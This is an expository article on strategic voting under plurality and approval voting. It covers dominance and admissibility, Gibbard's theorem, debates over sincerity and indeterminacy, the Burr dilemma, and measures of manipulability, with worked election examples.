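# Strategic manipulation under plurality and approval voting: theory and laboratory evidence

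## The two voting rules and what counts as manipulation

Plurality voting and approval voting both choose a single winner, the candidate with the most votes. Under plurality, each voter votes for one candidate. Under approval voting, each voter can vote for as many candidates as they like, giving one vote to each without ranking them. Plurality is among the most common rules in public elections. Approval voting is rarer, though several learned societies use it, including the American Mathematical Society. Voters in Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it for city elections in 2018, but the state banned it in 2025.

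With only two candidates, a voter can never do better than to vote for the one they prefer. With three or more, a voter's best ballot may depend on how others vote. A voter who chooses a ballot for its expected effect on the result, given how others may vote, is voting strategically. Much of the literature prefers the harsher term "manipulation", although the voter does nothing illegal and casts one valid ballot like everyone else.

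Scholars have disagreed since the 1970s about which of the two rules is more open to manipulation. Some argue that approval voting gives voters less to gain from it. Others say plurality is harder to manipulate, and have cited a 2015 laboratory experiment by the political scientist Anna Bassi as support. Still others argue that manipulation matters only for its effect on who wins, and that this effect may even be good. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what counts as manipulation, because an honest voter under approval voting usually has more than one honest ballot to choose from.

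### An election with nine voters

Most later work uses definitions that go back to Brams and Fishburn's *Approval Voting* (1978). Given any two candidates, a voter either prefers one or is indifferent between them. These comparisons are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Brams and Fishburn do not consider how strong these preferences are. A voter has dichotomous preferences if they sort the candidates into a better group and a worse group and are indifferent within each.

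Suppose nine voters are choosing among three candidates, A, B and C. Four want C and are indifferent between A and B, so their preferences are dichotomous. Three rank A first, B second and C last, and two rank B first, A second and C last. This is called a divided majority, because five of the nine voters prefer both A and B to C but disagree about which of the two is better, while the minority all support C.

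In two-way contests, A beats C by 5 to 4, B beats C by 5 to 4, and A beats B by 3 to 2, with the four C voters indifferent. A is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate in two-way majority contests, and C is the Condorcet loser, who loses to every other candidate. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in 1785 that the Condorcet winner should win whenever there is one. Some elections have none because majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

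Under plurality, if all nine vote for their favourites, C, the Condorcet loser, wins with 4 votes to A's 3 and B's 2. The two B voters can prevent this by voting for A, who then beats C by 5 to 4. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) uses the term "compromising" for this strategy of giving up on a favourite to keep out the candidate one likes least. The three A voters could instead compromise on B, who would also beat C by 5 to 4. But if both groups compromise at once, B gets 3 votes, A gets 2, and C wins with 4.

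Brams and Fishburn's example of this pattern was the 1970 U.S. Senate race in New York. James Buckley, the conservative, won with 39 percent of the vote, against 37 percent for Richard Ottinger and 24 percent for Charles Goodell, both more liberal. Brams and Fishburn were almost certain that a majority preferred either of the two losers to Buckley.

Under approval voting, the five majority voters can defeat C without abandoning either A or B. If all five approve both, A and B tie at 5 and C has 4. A tie-break would then decide between A and B, which gives each side a reason to vote differently. If one A voter drops B, B falls to 4 and A wins outright with 5. This is called truncation, which means withholding approval from an acceptable candidate to help one's favourite. One of the B voters could likewise drop A and make B the winner.

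C can win if A voters and B voters both truncate. Each A voter who truncates lowers B's total by one, and vice versa, while C stays at 4. One truncation on each side ties all three candidates, and two on each side are enough for C to win. If all five A and B voters drop their second choice, the totals are the same as under sincere plurality voting.

| Rule | What the majority voters do | A | B | C | Result |
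|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | All vote for their favourites | 3 | 2 | 4 | C wins |
| Plurality | Both B voters switch to A | 5 | 0 | 4 | A wins |
| Approval | All approve A and B | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Approval | One A voter drops B | 5 | 4 | 4 | A wins |
| Approval | One A voter drops B, one B voter drops A | 4 | 4 | 4 | Three-way tie |
| Approval | All drop their second choice | 3 | 2 | 4 | C wins |

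### Sincere, dominated and admissible ballots

Under plurality, a sincere ballot is a vote for one's favourite. Under approval voting, a ballot is sincere if, for every candidate it approves, it also approves every candidate the voter likes better. An A voter in the nine-voter election can therefore sincerely approve A alone or both A and B. A ballot for B alone is insincere because it leaves out A, whom the voter prefers.

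Approval voting gives voters more possible ballots than plurality voting does. With *m* candidates, a plurality voter has *m* + 1 options, one for each candidate plus abstention. An approval voter has 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 options with different effects, since approving everybody changes the result no more than approving nobody. With three candidates, a plurality voter has 4 options and an approval voter has 7. With five candidates, the numbers are 6 and 31. In response to the concern that the extra ballots create more opportunities for manipulation, Brams and Fishburn pointed out that many of them are ballots no sensible voter would cast.

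Brams and Fishburn judge ballots by dominance. For a given voter, one ballot dominates another if its result is at least as good however other people vote, and better in at least one case. A ballot is admissible if no other permitted ballot dominates it. To compare results that include ties, they assume that a voter who prefers A to B also prefers a win for A to a tie between the two, and that tie to a win for B.

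Suppose a voter whose favourite is A is considering approving only B. Adding A to the ballot gives A one more vote and leaves the totals for B and C unchanged. If the extra vote changes the result, it moves A into a tie or a win, so approving both A and B dominates approving only B. This argument fails under plurality because the voter must take the vote away from B to give it to A. A vote for B is admissible under plurality and may be the voter's best ballot.

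Brams and Fishburn worked out which ballots are admissible with any number of candidates, for voters who are not indifferent among all of them. Under approval voting, a ballot is admissible if and only if it includes all of the voter's most-liked candidates and none of the least-liked. Under plurality, a vote for any candidate outside the least-liked group is admissible. The four C voters have one admissible ballot under either rule, a vote for C alone. An A voter has two under either rule: A or B under plurality, and A alone or A with B under approval voting. Both approval ballots are sincere, but the plurality vote for B is not.

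That contrast depends on there being three candidates. A voter who ranks four candidates A, B, C, D may approve A and C but not B, which is admissible though insincere. Brams and Fishburn imagined such a voter among others who all treat A and B as equals and C and D as equals. Unlike any sincere ballot, this one makes A the sole winner if A and B are clearly ahead and C the sole winner if C and D are ahead.

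Knowing that voters will cast sincere and admissible ballots also gives little help in predicting who will win, as Laslier and Sanver (2010) concluded in *The Basic Approval Voting Game*, a survey of game-theoretic results on approval voting. In the nine-voter election, for example, every approval ballot in the table is sincere and admissible, yet the winner may be A or C, and B would win if only one B voter truncated.

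### Gibbard's theorem

Under both rules, then, some voters can't choose their best vote without guessing how others will vote. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this is true of almost any rule. His theorem is about what he called game forms. A game form is a procedure without any element of chance in which each participant picks an action from a list and the combination of actions determines the outcome. An action is dominant for a participant if it serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. Gibbard showed that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes and every participant has a dominant action whatever their preferences, then it has a dictator, someone who can bring about any of the outcomes alone.

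Approval voting fits this description. A voter's actions are the sets of candidates they may approve, and if a fixed rule such as alphabetical order breaks ties, the ballots determine one winner. No voter is a dictator, so some voters, with some preferences, have no ballot that is best in all circumstances.

One of the two B voters is in that position. Suppose the other four majority voters approve both A and B, so that each candidate has 4 votes before this voter's ballot. Approving only B makes B win, while approving both creates a tie between A and B, which A wins alphabetically. If the other four instead approve only their favourites, A has 3 votes, B has 1 and C has 4. Approving only B then lets C win, while approving both creates a tie between A and C, which A wins. The voter should truncate in the first case but not in the second, and cannot work out which case applies from their own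 preferences alone.

Gibbard's proof uses an earlier impossibility result, Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining individual rankings into a collective one. Vlek (2009) lays out the steps in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*. The proof starts with a game form in which everyone always has a dominant action. Each voter reports a ranking, and the procedure carries out the action that is dominant for someone with that ranking. Gibbard then builds a collective ranking from the results. To compare two outcomes *x* and *y*, he moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeps each voter's own order between them, puts all other outcomes below in a fixed order, and sees which one wins. This collective ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Since Arrow had proved that no ranking method meets all the conditions when there are three or more options, there must be a dictator,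 who also controls the original game form.

The better-known Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1975, is narrower because it covers only rules under which a ballot ranks all the candidates. According to the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, it applies when the rule always picks a single winner, there are at least three candidates, and voters may hold any preferences. Any such rule that can elect at least three of the candidates either has a dictator or will sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false ranking.

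The theorem treats manipulation as submitting a false ranking, which presupposes a true one. Endriss, in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* (2007), gave two reasons why it does not apply directly to approval voting. An approval ballot is not a full ranking, and a given ranking does not determine a unique sincere ballot. Plurality ballots are not rankings either, but a voter with one favourite has only one sincere plurality ballot, and Endriss noted that the theorem's conclusion carries over to plurality, although strictly this has to be checked separately. Gibbard's theorem avoids the difficulty because it concerns game forms, which involve no notion of honesty. Whether an action is dominant depends on what it achieves. As Vlek's summary makes plain, one can call a game form manipulable only after specifying which action would honestly represent each set of preferences.

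Neither theorem measures how often a voter can benefit from strategy, how much they could gain, or how much they would need to know. Both rules fail Gibbard's test, so it can't be used to rank them. The test also allows exceptions when preferences are simple. Under approval voting, the four C voters have a dominant ballot, as does every voter with dichotomous preferences. Brams and Fishburn based part of their case for approval voting on this fact.

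### When a manipulator votes sincerely

Under plurality, a voter with one favourite who gains by casting some other ballot has voted insincerely, so manipulation and insincere voting are the same act. The B voter who switches to A is an example.

Under approval voting, a ballot can be both strategic and sincere. Suppose a voter ranks A first and B second, and A and B will tie if the voter approves both. The voter can make A win by dropping B. Both ballots are sincere by the usual definition, because neither leaves out a candidate the voter prefers to one it includes. An observer therefore cannot tell from a ballot for A alone whether the voter dropped B to change the result or finds only A acceptable.

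Endriss went further in the later *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, arguing that one cannot meaningfully ask whether an approval ballot is truthful. Four candidates allow 24 strict rankings but only 16 approval ballots, so a ballot cannot fully express a voter's preferences, and voters can hardly be faulted for that. Ballots can still be judged by the weaker standard of sincerity.

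Researchers define manipulation differently, and their results depend on the definition. In the 2007 paper, Endriss counts a voter as having reason to manipulate only if some insincere ballot gives a better result than every sincere one. Under this definition, choosing strategically among sincere ballots is not manipulation, so the truncating A voter is not a manipulator. Lehtinen (2010), in *Behavioral heterogeneity under approval and plurality voting*, distinguishes strategic behaviour from strategic voting. If strategic voting means supporting a candidate while passing over one the voter likes better, then the approval voters in Lehtinen's model engage in strategic behaviour but not in strategic voting. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The Effect of Approval Balloting on Strategic Voting under Alternative Decision Rules*, distinguish five forms of sincere and insincere approval voting. They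 study approval ballots in elections with several stages and find that most strategic voting there is truncation.

A stricter definition of sincerity again gives each voter only one sincere approval ballot, but it requires a measure of how much the voter likes each candidate. Robert Weber, in an article also titled *Approval Voting*, treats voters as sincere if they approve every candidate they value above the average of the field. Lehtinen uses the midpoint of the voter's own scale as the cut-off. With three candidates the two rules agree, since a second choice is above the average exactly when it is closer in value to the first choice than to the third. Suppose an A voter values a win by A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0. Under either rule the sincere ballot approves A and B, so dropping B becomes insincere as well as strategic. If B were worth only 4, the sincere ballot would approve only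 A.

The political scientist Richard Niemi thought it a weakness of approval voting that a voter can have more than one sincere ballot. In a 1984 article that Endriss quotes, he wrote that approval voting "almost begs voters to behave strategically". An honest plurality voter just votes for their favourite, but an honest approval voter still has to decide how many candidates to approve, and an obvious way to decide is to consider how others are likely to vote. This is a strong objection to the claim that approval voting spares voters from strategy, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that approval voters seldom need to abandon their favourite. In the nine-voter election, the majority can stop C from winning under approval voting without anyone abandoning their favourite, which is impossible under plurality.

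### Measuring the result

One can also look at who wins instead of at the ballots, and two measures are common. Condorcet efficiency is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Payoff efficiency is how close the voters' total payoff from the winner comes to the largest total that any candidate would have given them. In a laboratory election, the payoffs are money the experimenter pays each subject according to which candidate wins.

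The two measures can disagree because the first depends only on which candidates voters prefer, while the second also depends on how strongly they prefer them. Suppose each voter in the nine-voter election gets 10 if their favourite wins, A and B voters get 6 if their second choice wins, and every other result gives a voter 0. A win for A is then worth 42 in total, compared with 40 for C and 38 for B, so A is best on both measures. If a second choice is worth only 4, A is still the Condorcet winner, but a win for A is worth 38 in total, less than the 40 for C. Voters who are sincere in Weber's sense would then approve only their favourite, and C would win with 4 votes to A's 3 and B's 2. This result has the highest possible payoff efficiency, even though C is the Condorcet loser.

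## The case that approval leaves less to gain from manipulation

Brams and Fishburn argued in 1978 that approval voting is "the most sincere and most strategyproof" of all the rules under which voters cast a single ballot and do not rank the candidates. They never claimed that it frees voters from strategy. In this comparison, a rule is sincere for a particular voter if all of that voter's admissible ballots are sincere. It is strategyproof for the voter if only one ballot is admissible, because the voter then gains nothing from finding out how others will vote. Brams and Fishburn developed the case in a 1983 book, whose summary lists "relative invulnerability to insincere or strategic voting" among the benefits of approval voting.

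### Why the favourite stays on the ballot

Under approval voting, a voter whose favourite is A does better to approve both A and B than B alone, and the same argument covers any ballot that leaves out A. Adding A raises only A's total, by one vote. This changes the result only if A was one vote behind the leader and now ties for first, or was already tied for first and now wins outright. The voter likes nobody better than A, so neither change makes the result worse. When A and a less-liked candidate are tied well ahead of the rest, the extra vote makes the result better because A wins outright. The ballot with A therefore dominates the ballot without A. The proof assumes that a voter does not mind a candidate joining a tie if they like that candidate at least as much as everyone already in it.

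Similar reasoning shows that a voter has no reason to approve the candidate they like least. Suppose a voter has approved that candidate, Z, and then crosses Z off. If Z was tied for first, the others in the tie now win. If Z was winning by one vote, Z now ties with whoever was one vote behind. Otherwise the result stays the same. The voter therefore never loses by crossing Z off, and gains whenever Z was tied for first with someone the voter prefers.

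No other ballot dominates one that includes all the voter's most-liked candidates and none of the least-liked. Any rival ballot must either drop some candidate X or add some candidate Y. If it drops X, it does worse when X and the least-liked candidate are level before this voter votes and everyone else is far behind. The original ballot then elects X, while the rival leaves a tie or elects the least-liked candidate. If it adds Y, it does worse when Y and the favourite are level at that point and far ahead of the others, because the original ballot elects the favourite outright and the rival does not.

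### Voters who see two groups

If a voter likes A, B and C equally and dislikes D and E equally, the only admissible ballot approves only A, B and C. This ballot is also the best one whatever anyone else does, because the voter can reach it from any other ballot by adding the missing favourites and removing the disliked candidates one at a time, and no step makes the result worse.

Plurality has no such ballot for this voter. Votes for A, B and C are all admissible, and the best choice depends on which of the three has a chance of beating D and E. So even a voter with simple preferences may have to guess how others will vote.

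If every voter has dichotomous preferences and casts an admissible ballot, approval voting also elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Voters who approve both or neither of two candidates, A and B, don't affect the difference between their totals, so A finishes ahead of B exactly when more voters prefer A to B than B to A. Brams and Fishburn showed that no other rule in their comparison guarantees the election of the Condorcet winner under these conditions. Suppose one voter likes only A, four like only B, and four like A and C equally. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 5 to 4 and C by 1 to 0. Under approval voting, A wins with 5 votes to 4 each for B and C. Under plurality, if two of the voters who like A and C equally choose C, B wins with 4 votes to A's 3 and C's 2.

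### Three groups and the ranking of rules

If a voter also has a middle group, an admissible approval ballot still includes the whole top group and nobody from the bottom. The voter only decides which middle candidates to add. Any choice gives a sincere ballot, because it already includes everyone the voter prefers to a middle candidate. In a three-candidate race no voter can have more than three groups, so every admissible approval ballot is sincere, however finely voters distinguish between candidates.

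Brams and Fishburn compared approval voting with every rule that restricts how many candidates a voter may vote for. Plurality allows one, while another rule might require exactly two, or allow one or three but not two. Within this family, only approval voting is strategyproof for every voter who sorts the candidates into two groups of equally liked candidates, and only approval voting is sincere for every voter with three groups. No rule in the family is strategyproof for a voter with three or more groups, or sincere for a voter with four or more.

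When a voter divides the candidates into just two groups, favourites and disliked, the other rules are still open to manipulation because each forbids voting for some particular number of candidates. A voter with exactly that many favourites must either leave one out or add a disliked candidate, and the best one to leave out or add depends on the other ballots.

For four candidates, Brams and Fishburn counted the admissible ballots for each kind of preference. An equals sign means that the voter is indifferent.

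| Voter's preferences | Approval: admissible ballots | All sincere? | Plurality: admissible ballots | All sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A > B = C = D | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| A = B = C > D | 1 | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| A = B > C = D | 1 | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| A = B > C > D | 2 | Yes | 3 | No |
| A > B > C = D | 2 | Yes | 2 | No |
| A > B = C > D | 4 | Yes | 3 | No |
| A > B > C > D | 4 | No | 3 | No |

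Approval voting is sincere in six of the seven rows and plurality in three. But in the last two rows approval voting leaves the voter with more admissible ballots than plurality does, so anyone who measures the room for strategy by counting those ballots would prefer plurality there. The comparison leaves out all rules with ranked ballots and does not measure how much a voter can gain by choosing well.

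Brams and Fishburn (2002), in the handbook chapter *Voting Procedures*, did consider gains, assuming that all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. In a large electorate, an approval voter then does best to approve every candidate worth more than the average of the field. Weber counts this ballot as sincere, so a voter who knows nothing about the race has no reason to depart from it. Brams and Fishburn also found that voters' expected gains differ less under approval voting than under plurality. In their example, a voter who likes four candidates equally and despises a fifth can support all four under approval voting, but only one under plurality. However, the assumption of equal likelihood favours sincere voting. Voters who have seen a poll know that some results are much more likely than others, and that knowledge makes strategy worthwhile.

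### Where the protection ends

Approval voting stops being sincere in the last row of the table. Suppose the earlier voter, who ranks A, B, C and D in that order, thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, A and B are tied for first and the others are far behind. In the other, C and D are tied for first, with A and B far behind. The voter values a win by A at 10, B at 6, C at 3 and D at 0, and a random draw breaks any remaining tie.

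| Ballot | If A and B lead | If C and D lead | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A wins: 10 | C and D tie: 1.5 | 5.75 |
| A and B | A and B tie: 8 | C and D tie: 1.5 | 4.75 |
| A, B and C | A and B tie: 8 | C wins: 3 | 5.5 |
| A and C | A wins: 10 | C wins: 3 | 6.5 |

The insincere ballot for A and C is the best of all. The voter must approve A but not B to settle a tie between A and B, and C but not D to settle a tie between C and D. A sincere ballot that approves C must also approve B, so it cannot do both. A ballot for A and C therefore beats every sincere ballot, whatever values the voter assigns, as long as they have this strict ranking.

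The trailing candidates need to be at least two votes behind. Endriss gives a version with one other voter, who approves either A and B or C and D with equal probability. If that voter chooses C and D, a vote for A alone produces a three-way tie. With the values in the table, this possibility makes a vote for A alone worth about 7.2 on average, more than the 6.5 from voting for A and C. The problem does not arise in a larger electorate with a clear gap.

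In this example, A's and B's vote totals rise and fall together, as do C's and D's. That could happen if A and B belonged to one party, C and D belonged to another, and the voter did not know which party was ahead. *The strategic sincerity of Approval voting* (2014), which studies elections with an uncertain number of voters, traces one kind of insincere ballot to this sort of correlation. This kind can arise from the voter's ranking of the candidates alone. Voters may also skip a candidate who has no votes, but the article gives conditions on the strength of their preferences that rule this out.

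Uncertain voters can still cast sincere ballots. Endriss describes a model by Jean-François Laslier in which voters in a large electorate consider only the chance of a tie between two front-runners, and all vote sincerely.

### When a sincere ballot is good enough

Endriss found that a voter who knows all the other approval ballots never needs to cast an insincere one if a random draw breaks ties with equal chances and the voter wants the highest expected value. This holds for any number of candidates.

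Before one voter's ballot is counted, some candidates lead, some are exactly one vote behind, and the rest cannot win. If the voter approves a leader, only leaders can win, so the best possible result is an outright win for the leader the voter likes best. The voter can achieve this with a sincere ballot that approves that leader and everyone the voter likes better.

If the voter approves no leader, all the leaders tie, joined by any candidate the voter approves who was one vote behind. Adding such a candidate helps only if the voter values that candidate above the average of the tie. If the voter prefers some leader to a candidate who would help, an outright win for that leader is better than the whole tie, and a sincere ballot can produce it. If the voter prefers no leader to any such candidate, a sincere ballot can approve all the candidates who would help, along with everyone the voter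 likes better.

One of Endriss's examples shows how much depends on the tie-break. The voter learns that the others have given A 9 votes, B 10, C 9 and D 10. With the values used above, and an equal chance of winning for each tied candidate, approving only A creates a tie between A, B and D that is worth 5.33 to the voter. Approving A and B makes B win, which is worth 6. Approving A and C, which is insincere, creates a four-way tie worth 4.75. The sincere ballot for A and B is therefore best.

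Suppose that a chairperson breaks ties according to their own ranking, which the voter does not know. The voter thinks the chairperson ranks either A first, or C first and D second, with equal probability. The four-way tie then elects A or C and is worth 6.5 on average. The three-way tie elects A or D and is worth 5 on average, while a win for B is still worth 6. The insincere ballot is now the best one, even though the voter knows every other ballot.

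Under the theorem of Brams and Fishburn, a ballot for A and C is admissible because no other ballot does at least as well in every situation. Endriss's result is compatible with this because it concerns each situation separately. In any one situation, some sincere ballot does at least as well, provided that a fair draw settles ties. An insincere ballot can be useful when the voter doesn't know which situation will arise.

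A rule that gives voters a sincere best response is not necessarily strategyproof, because a voter may still need to know the other ballots to work out which sincere ballot to cast. *How long is a piece of string?* (2017) makes the same point and proves that voters also have a sincere best response under approval voting with several winners.

Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, questioned whether this is a fault. Perhaps the honest ballot depends on how others vote. If everyone else supports a voter's second choice, it may be a vote for the first choice alone, and if everyone else supports the third, it may be a vote for the first and second. On this view, a good rule may reward different ballots in different situations, as long as the most useful ballot is always honest.

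Wolitzky turned the idea into two requirements. First, a voter choosing which of two candidates to give a vote to should always do better by giving it to the one they prefer. Second, adding a vote for a candidate should help the voter if and only if they prefer that candidate to the result they would otherwise get. A rule that meets both requirements in every situation is called fully sincere.

Ordinary approval voting is not fully sincere, and neither is any other deterministic rule that counts votes for three or more candidates. When one candidate is far ahead, an extra vote changes nothing, so a voter has no positive reason to cast it. In the four-candidate example, approval voting also violates the requirement about choosing between two candidates. If C and D are tied, moving a vote from C to B makes the result worse for a voter who prefers B to C.

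Wolitzky proved that with three or more candidates, a fully sincere rule based only on vote totals must mix a fixed lottery with a lottery in which each candidate's chance equals their share of the votes. Random approval voting uses only the second lottery and lets voters approve as many candidates as they like. A candidate with 30 percent of all approvals has a 30 percent chance of winning.

One of Wolitzky's examples has two voters. The first values A at 5, B at 2, and C and D at 0. If the other voter approves only D, a vote for A alone gives an expected value of 2.5, and adding B would lower it to 2.33. If the other voter approves both C and D, a vote for A alone gives 1.67, and adding B raises it to 1.75. The first voter's best ballot therefore depends on the other voter's, but it is sincere in both cases. Approving C but not B would be insincere, and it is never the best choice, because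 replacing C with B would improve the first voter's expected result whatever the other voter did.

The drawback of this protection is that a candidate whom most voters reject can win by luck, which few electorates would accept for public office. Wolitzky's result therefore does more to show what complete protection would require than to support approval voting as people actually use it.

### Voters who see more than two groups

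The main objection to Brams and Fishburn's case is that few voters divide the candidates into just two groups. In their 2002 chapter, they accepted that strategyproofness "depends entirely on dichotomous preferences" and that sincerity is a weaker protection.

Evidence they reported in 1978 also suggests that two groups are often too few. D. R. Kiewiet used survey ratings of Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and George Wallace to estimate how people would have voted in the 1968 U.S. presidential election under approval voting. If people had approved everyone they found acceptable, 69.8 percent would have voted for Nixon and 60.8 percent for Humphrey, so at least 30 percent would have approved both. Some of these people may have been indifferent between the two, but those who preferred one had a reason to drop the other in a close race. Niemi's complaint about having several sincere ballots applies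 to these voters. Kiewiet's second estimate assumed that everyone would approve exactly one of the two, and their totals fell to 53.4 and 46.6 percent. Nixon wins either way, but the estimates show how far totals could move without anyone casting an insincere ballot.

The best reply is that the voter still never has to abandon their favourite. The proof that adding the favourite never makes the result worse holds however many candidates are running and however many groups the voter sees. The voter does not need to know the other ballots, so whatever they believe about the race, at least one of their best ballots includes the favourite. Even the insincere ballot in the four-candidate example includes A and skips only B.

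About 21 percent of voters said two months before the election that they would vote for Wallace, but only 13.5 percent did. In Kiewiet's second estimate, Wallace's supporters also vote for either Nixon or Humphrey, and Wallace receives votes from 21.3 percent of voters. His supporters can then help decide which of the leading candidates wins without hiding their support for him. Kiewiet assumed that they would vote this way, so the estimate illustrates the argument but does not test it.

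The guarantee applies to a single ballot in which the candidate with the most votes wins. Merrill and Nagel found that some multistage procedures can give approval voters a reason to vote insincerely. They still preferred approval voting to plurality for single-stage elections, but urged caution about adding rounds.

Approving the favourite also gives them no advantage over any other candidate the voter approves. An A voter in the nine-voter election who wants to help A beat B must therefore truncate, leaving B unapproved, and decide how much risk of a C victory to accept for a better chance of electing A.

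## The case that plurality is harder to manipulate

Critics of approval voting start with the fact that voters must decide whether to approve a candidate they rank between their favorite and their least favorite. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, accepted that the rule has remarkable qualities when everyone has dichotomous preferences, but called this assumption contrived and empirically unlikely. Without it, he argued, these qualities give way to "some rather undesirable features", above all the temptation to choose strategically among several sincere ballots.

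Suppose a voter values a win by A at 10, by B at 6 and by C at 0, and has already decided to approve A. Also approving B can change the winner in two kinds of close race. If B is level with C, the voter gains 6 from the extra vote, and if B is level with A, the voter loses 4. Ignoring three-way ties, the voter should approve B if a close race between B and C is more than two-thirds as likely as one between A and B. This calculation is no harder than the one a plurality voter makes when thinking of deserting A for B, but a plurality voter who votes honestly doesn't need to make it.

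Niemi also considered what he called sophisticated voters, who rule out their own dominated ballots, assume that everyone else does the same, and repeat the process until they can rule out nothing more. Even with these voters, approval voting does not always elect the Condorcet winner. Niemi found a condition under which it may always do so, but some voters then have to vote for candidates they disapprove of.

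### One electorate, several winners

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, expected to find that approval voting improved on most other rules, but judged it worse than plurality. They object that under approval voting, the voters' rankings do not determine who wins, even if everyone votes sincerely.

In their example, six voters rank the candidates A, C, B, five rank them B, C, A, and four rank them C, B, A. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 9 to 6 and B by 10 to 5. A is the Condorcet loser but wins under plurality with 6 votes. Under approval voting, the winner depends on how many voters add their second choice.

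| Who adds a second choice | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Two of the C voters add B | 6 | 7 | 4 | B |
| Three of the A voters add C | 6 | 5 | 7 | C |
| Everybody | 6 | 9 | 15 | C |

Any candidate can win here, but not quite every full order is possible, although Saari and Van Newenhizen wrote that any result is. For A to finish first, C second and B third, C would need more than 5 votes but fewer than 6. With 30 voters in the same proportions, this order is possible too.

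They proved that, for three or more candidates, some electorates can produce every possible finishing order under sincere approval voting. The proof starts with an electorate in which each possible ranking is held by the same number of voters. If everyone approves the same number of candidates, all the candidates tie. Starting from an even mixture of short and long ballots, small changes in how many candidates particular voters approve can push the totals in any direction. The result also holds for electorates that differ slightly from this one, so it does not depend on a perfect balance of opinion.

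Plurality can also elect the Condorcet winner in an electorate where approval voting could elect any of the candidates. Suppose eleven voters hold these rankings: three A, B, C; two A, C, B; one B, A, C; three B, C, A; and two C, A, B. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 7 to 4 and C by 6 to 5. A also wins under sincere plurality voting, with 5 votes to B's 4 and C's 2. Under approval voting, B wins with 7 votes if only the three voters who rank A, B, C also approve their second choice. C wins with 7 if only the five voters who rank C second do so.

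Saari and Van Newenhizen concluded that a voter can manipulate approval voting without misrepresenting anything, because "the system itself provides the manipulative tools".

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this indeterminacy is a virtue. Two people with the same ranking may feel very differently about their second choice, and approval voting lets them cast different ballots. In the fifteen-voter example, A's supporters might also approve C if they like C nearly as much as A, but not if they like C hardly more than B. They argued that this flexibility makes the result reflect strength of preference, leads to better choices, and removes voters' incentive to misrepresent their preferences. Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured the Borda count, which gives candidates points according to their position on each ranked ballot. Brams and colleagues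 used data from a recent election to argue that it is highly vulnerable to strategic voters.

In a reply, *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* (1988), Saari and Van Newenhizen objected that Brams and colleagues had not weighed the benefits of approval voting against its drawbacks. They also argued that results are indeterminate for a wide range of electorates.

The two sides disagree about why voters approve different numbers of candidates. The variation carries useful information if it reflects how much voters like their second choice, but it may make the result worse if it reflects their guesses about how others will vote.

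The theorems also give little information about how likely each result is. Saari and Van Newenhizen had called the results random in a 1985 working paper, *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, but they acknowledged in the 1988 article that finding the likeliest results would require a probability model. In a crude model, each of the fifteen voters tosses a fair coin to decide whether to also approve their second choice. C, the Condorcet winner, then wins outright about 85 percent of the time, B about 6 percent of the time, and A about once in 2,700 elections. Most of the remaining elections end in ties. Real voters don't toss coins, and if nearly all of them approved only their first choice, A would win, as under plurality. Even so, the candidates are not equally likely to win just because any of them could.

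### The Burr dilemma

Mass truncation is most tempting when two candidates appeal to the same voters. The political scientist Jack Nagel called the resulting problem the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr. In the U.S. presidential election of 1800, each elector cast two votes without saying which was for president. All 73 electors of Thomas Jefferson's party voted for both Jefferson and his running mate Burr, and the tie left the House of Representatives to choose between them. To avoid such a tie, some supporters have to withhold votes from one of the two allies, and each ally would like the other to lose those votes.

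Suppose 31 of 100 voters rank A first and B second, 29 rank B first and A second, and 40 want only C. A and B voters value their favourite at 10, their second choice at 6 and C at 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If each camp votes as a bloc, the results are as follows, with the value to each A voter first and to each B voter second.

| | B camp approves both | B camp approves only B |
|---|---|---|
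| **A camp approves both** | A and B tie: 8, 8 | B wins: 6, 10 |
| **A camp approves only A** | A wins: 10, 6 | C wins: 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. The A camp does better to truncate if the B camp approves both, and to approve both if the B camp truncates. Each camp therefore wants to convince the other that it will truncate. If both do, C wins with 40 votes, although 60 of the 100 voters like C least.

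Organisation may make this worse. Merrill and Nagel found that coalitions increase their members' incentive to truncate, and a candidate who suspects an ally of asking for single votes has a reason to do the same.

Plurality does not remove the danger. In this electorate, C wins under plurality if everyone votes sincerely, and stopping C takes at least ten B voters switching to A or twelve A voters switching to B. Under approval voting, C wins outright only if at least 21 voters in each camp truncate, which is about two-thirds of the A camp and nearly three-quarters of the B camp. The better argument for plurality is that its danger is familiar and, as Green-Armytage notes, parties deal with it by holding primaries and fielding one candidate. Approval voting gives allies less reason to do this, so A and B are more likely to compete for the same voters.

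### Counting manipulable elections

Examples like these show what can happen but not how often. To compare rules, researchers take many possible elections, work out who would win each under sincere voting, and count those in which a voter could get a better result by voting differently.

Laiho (2026) reviews these measures in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*. The best known, the Nitzan–Kelly index, is the share of all possible combinations of rankings in which at least one voter can gain. With *m* candidates and *n* voters, there are (*m*!)<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Treating them all as equally likely is called the impartial culture assumption.

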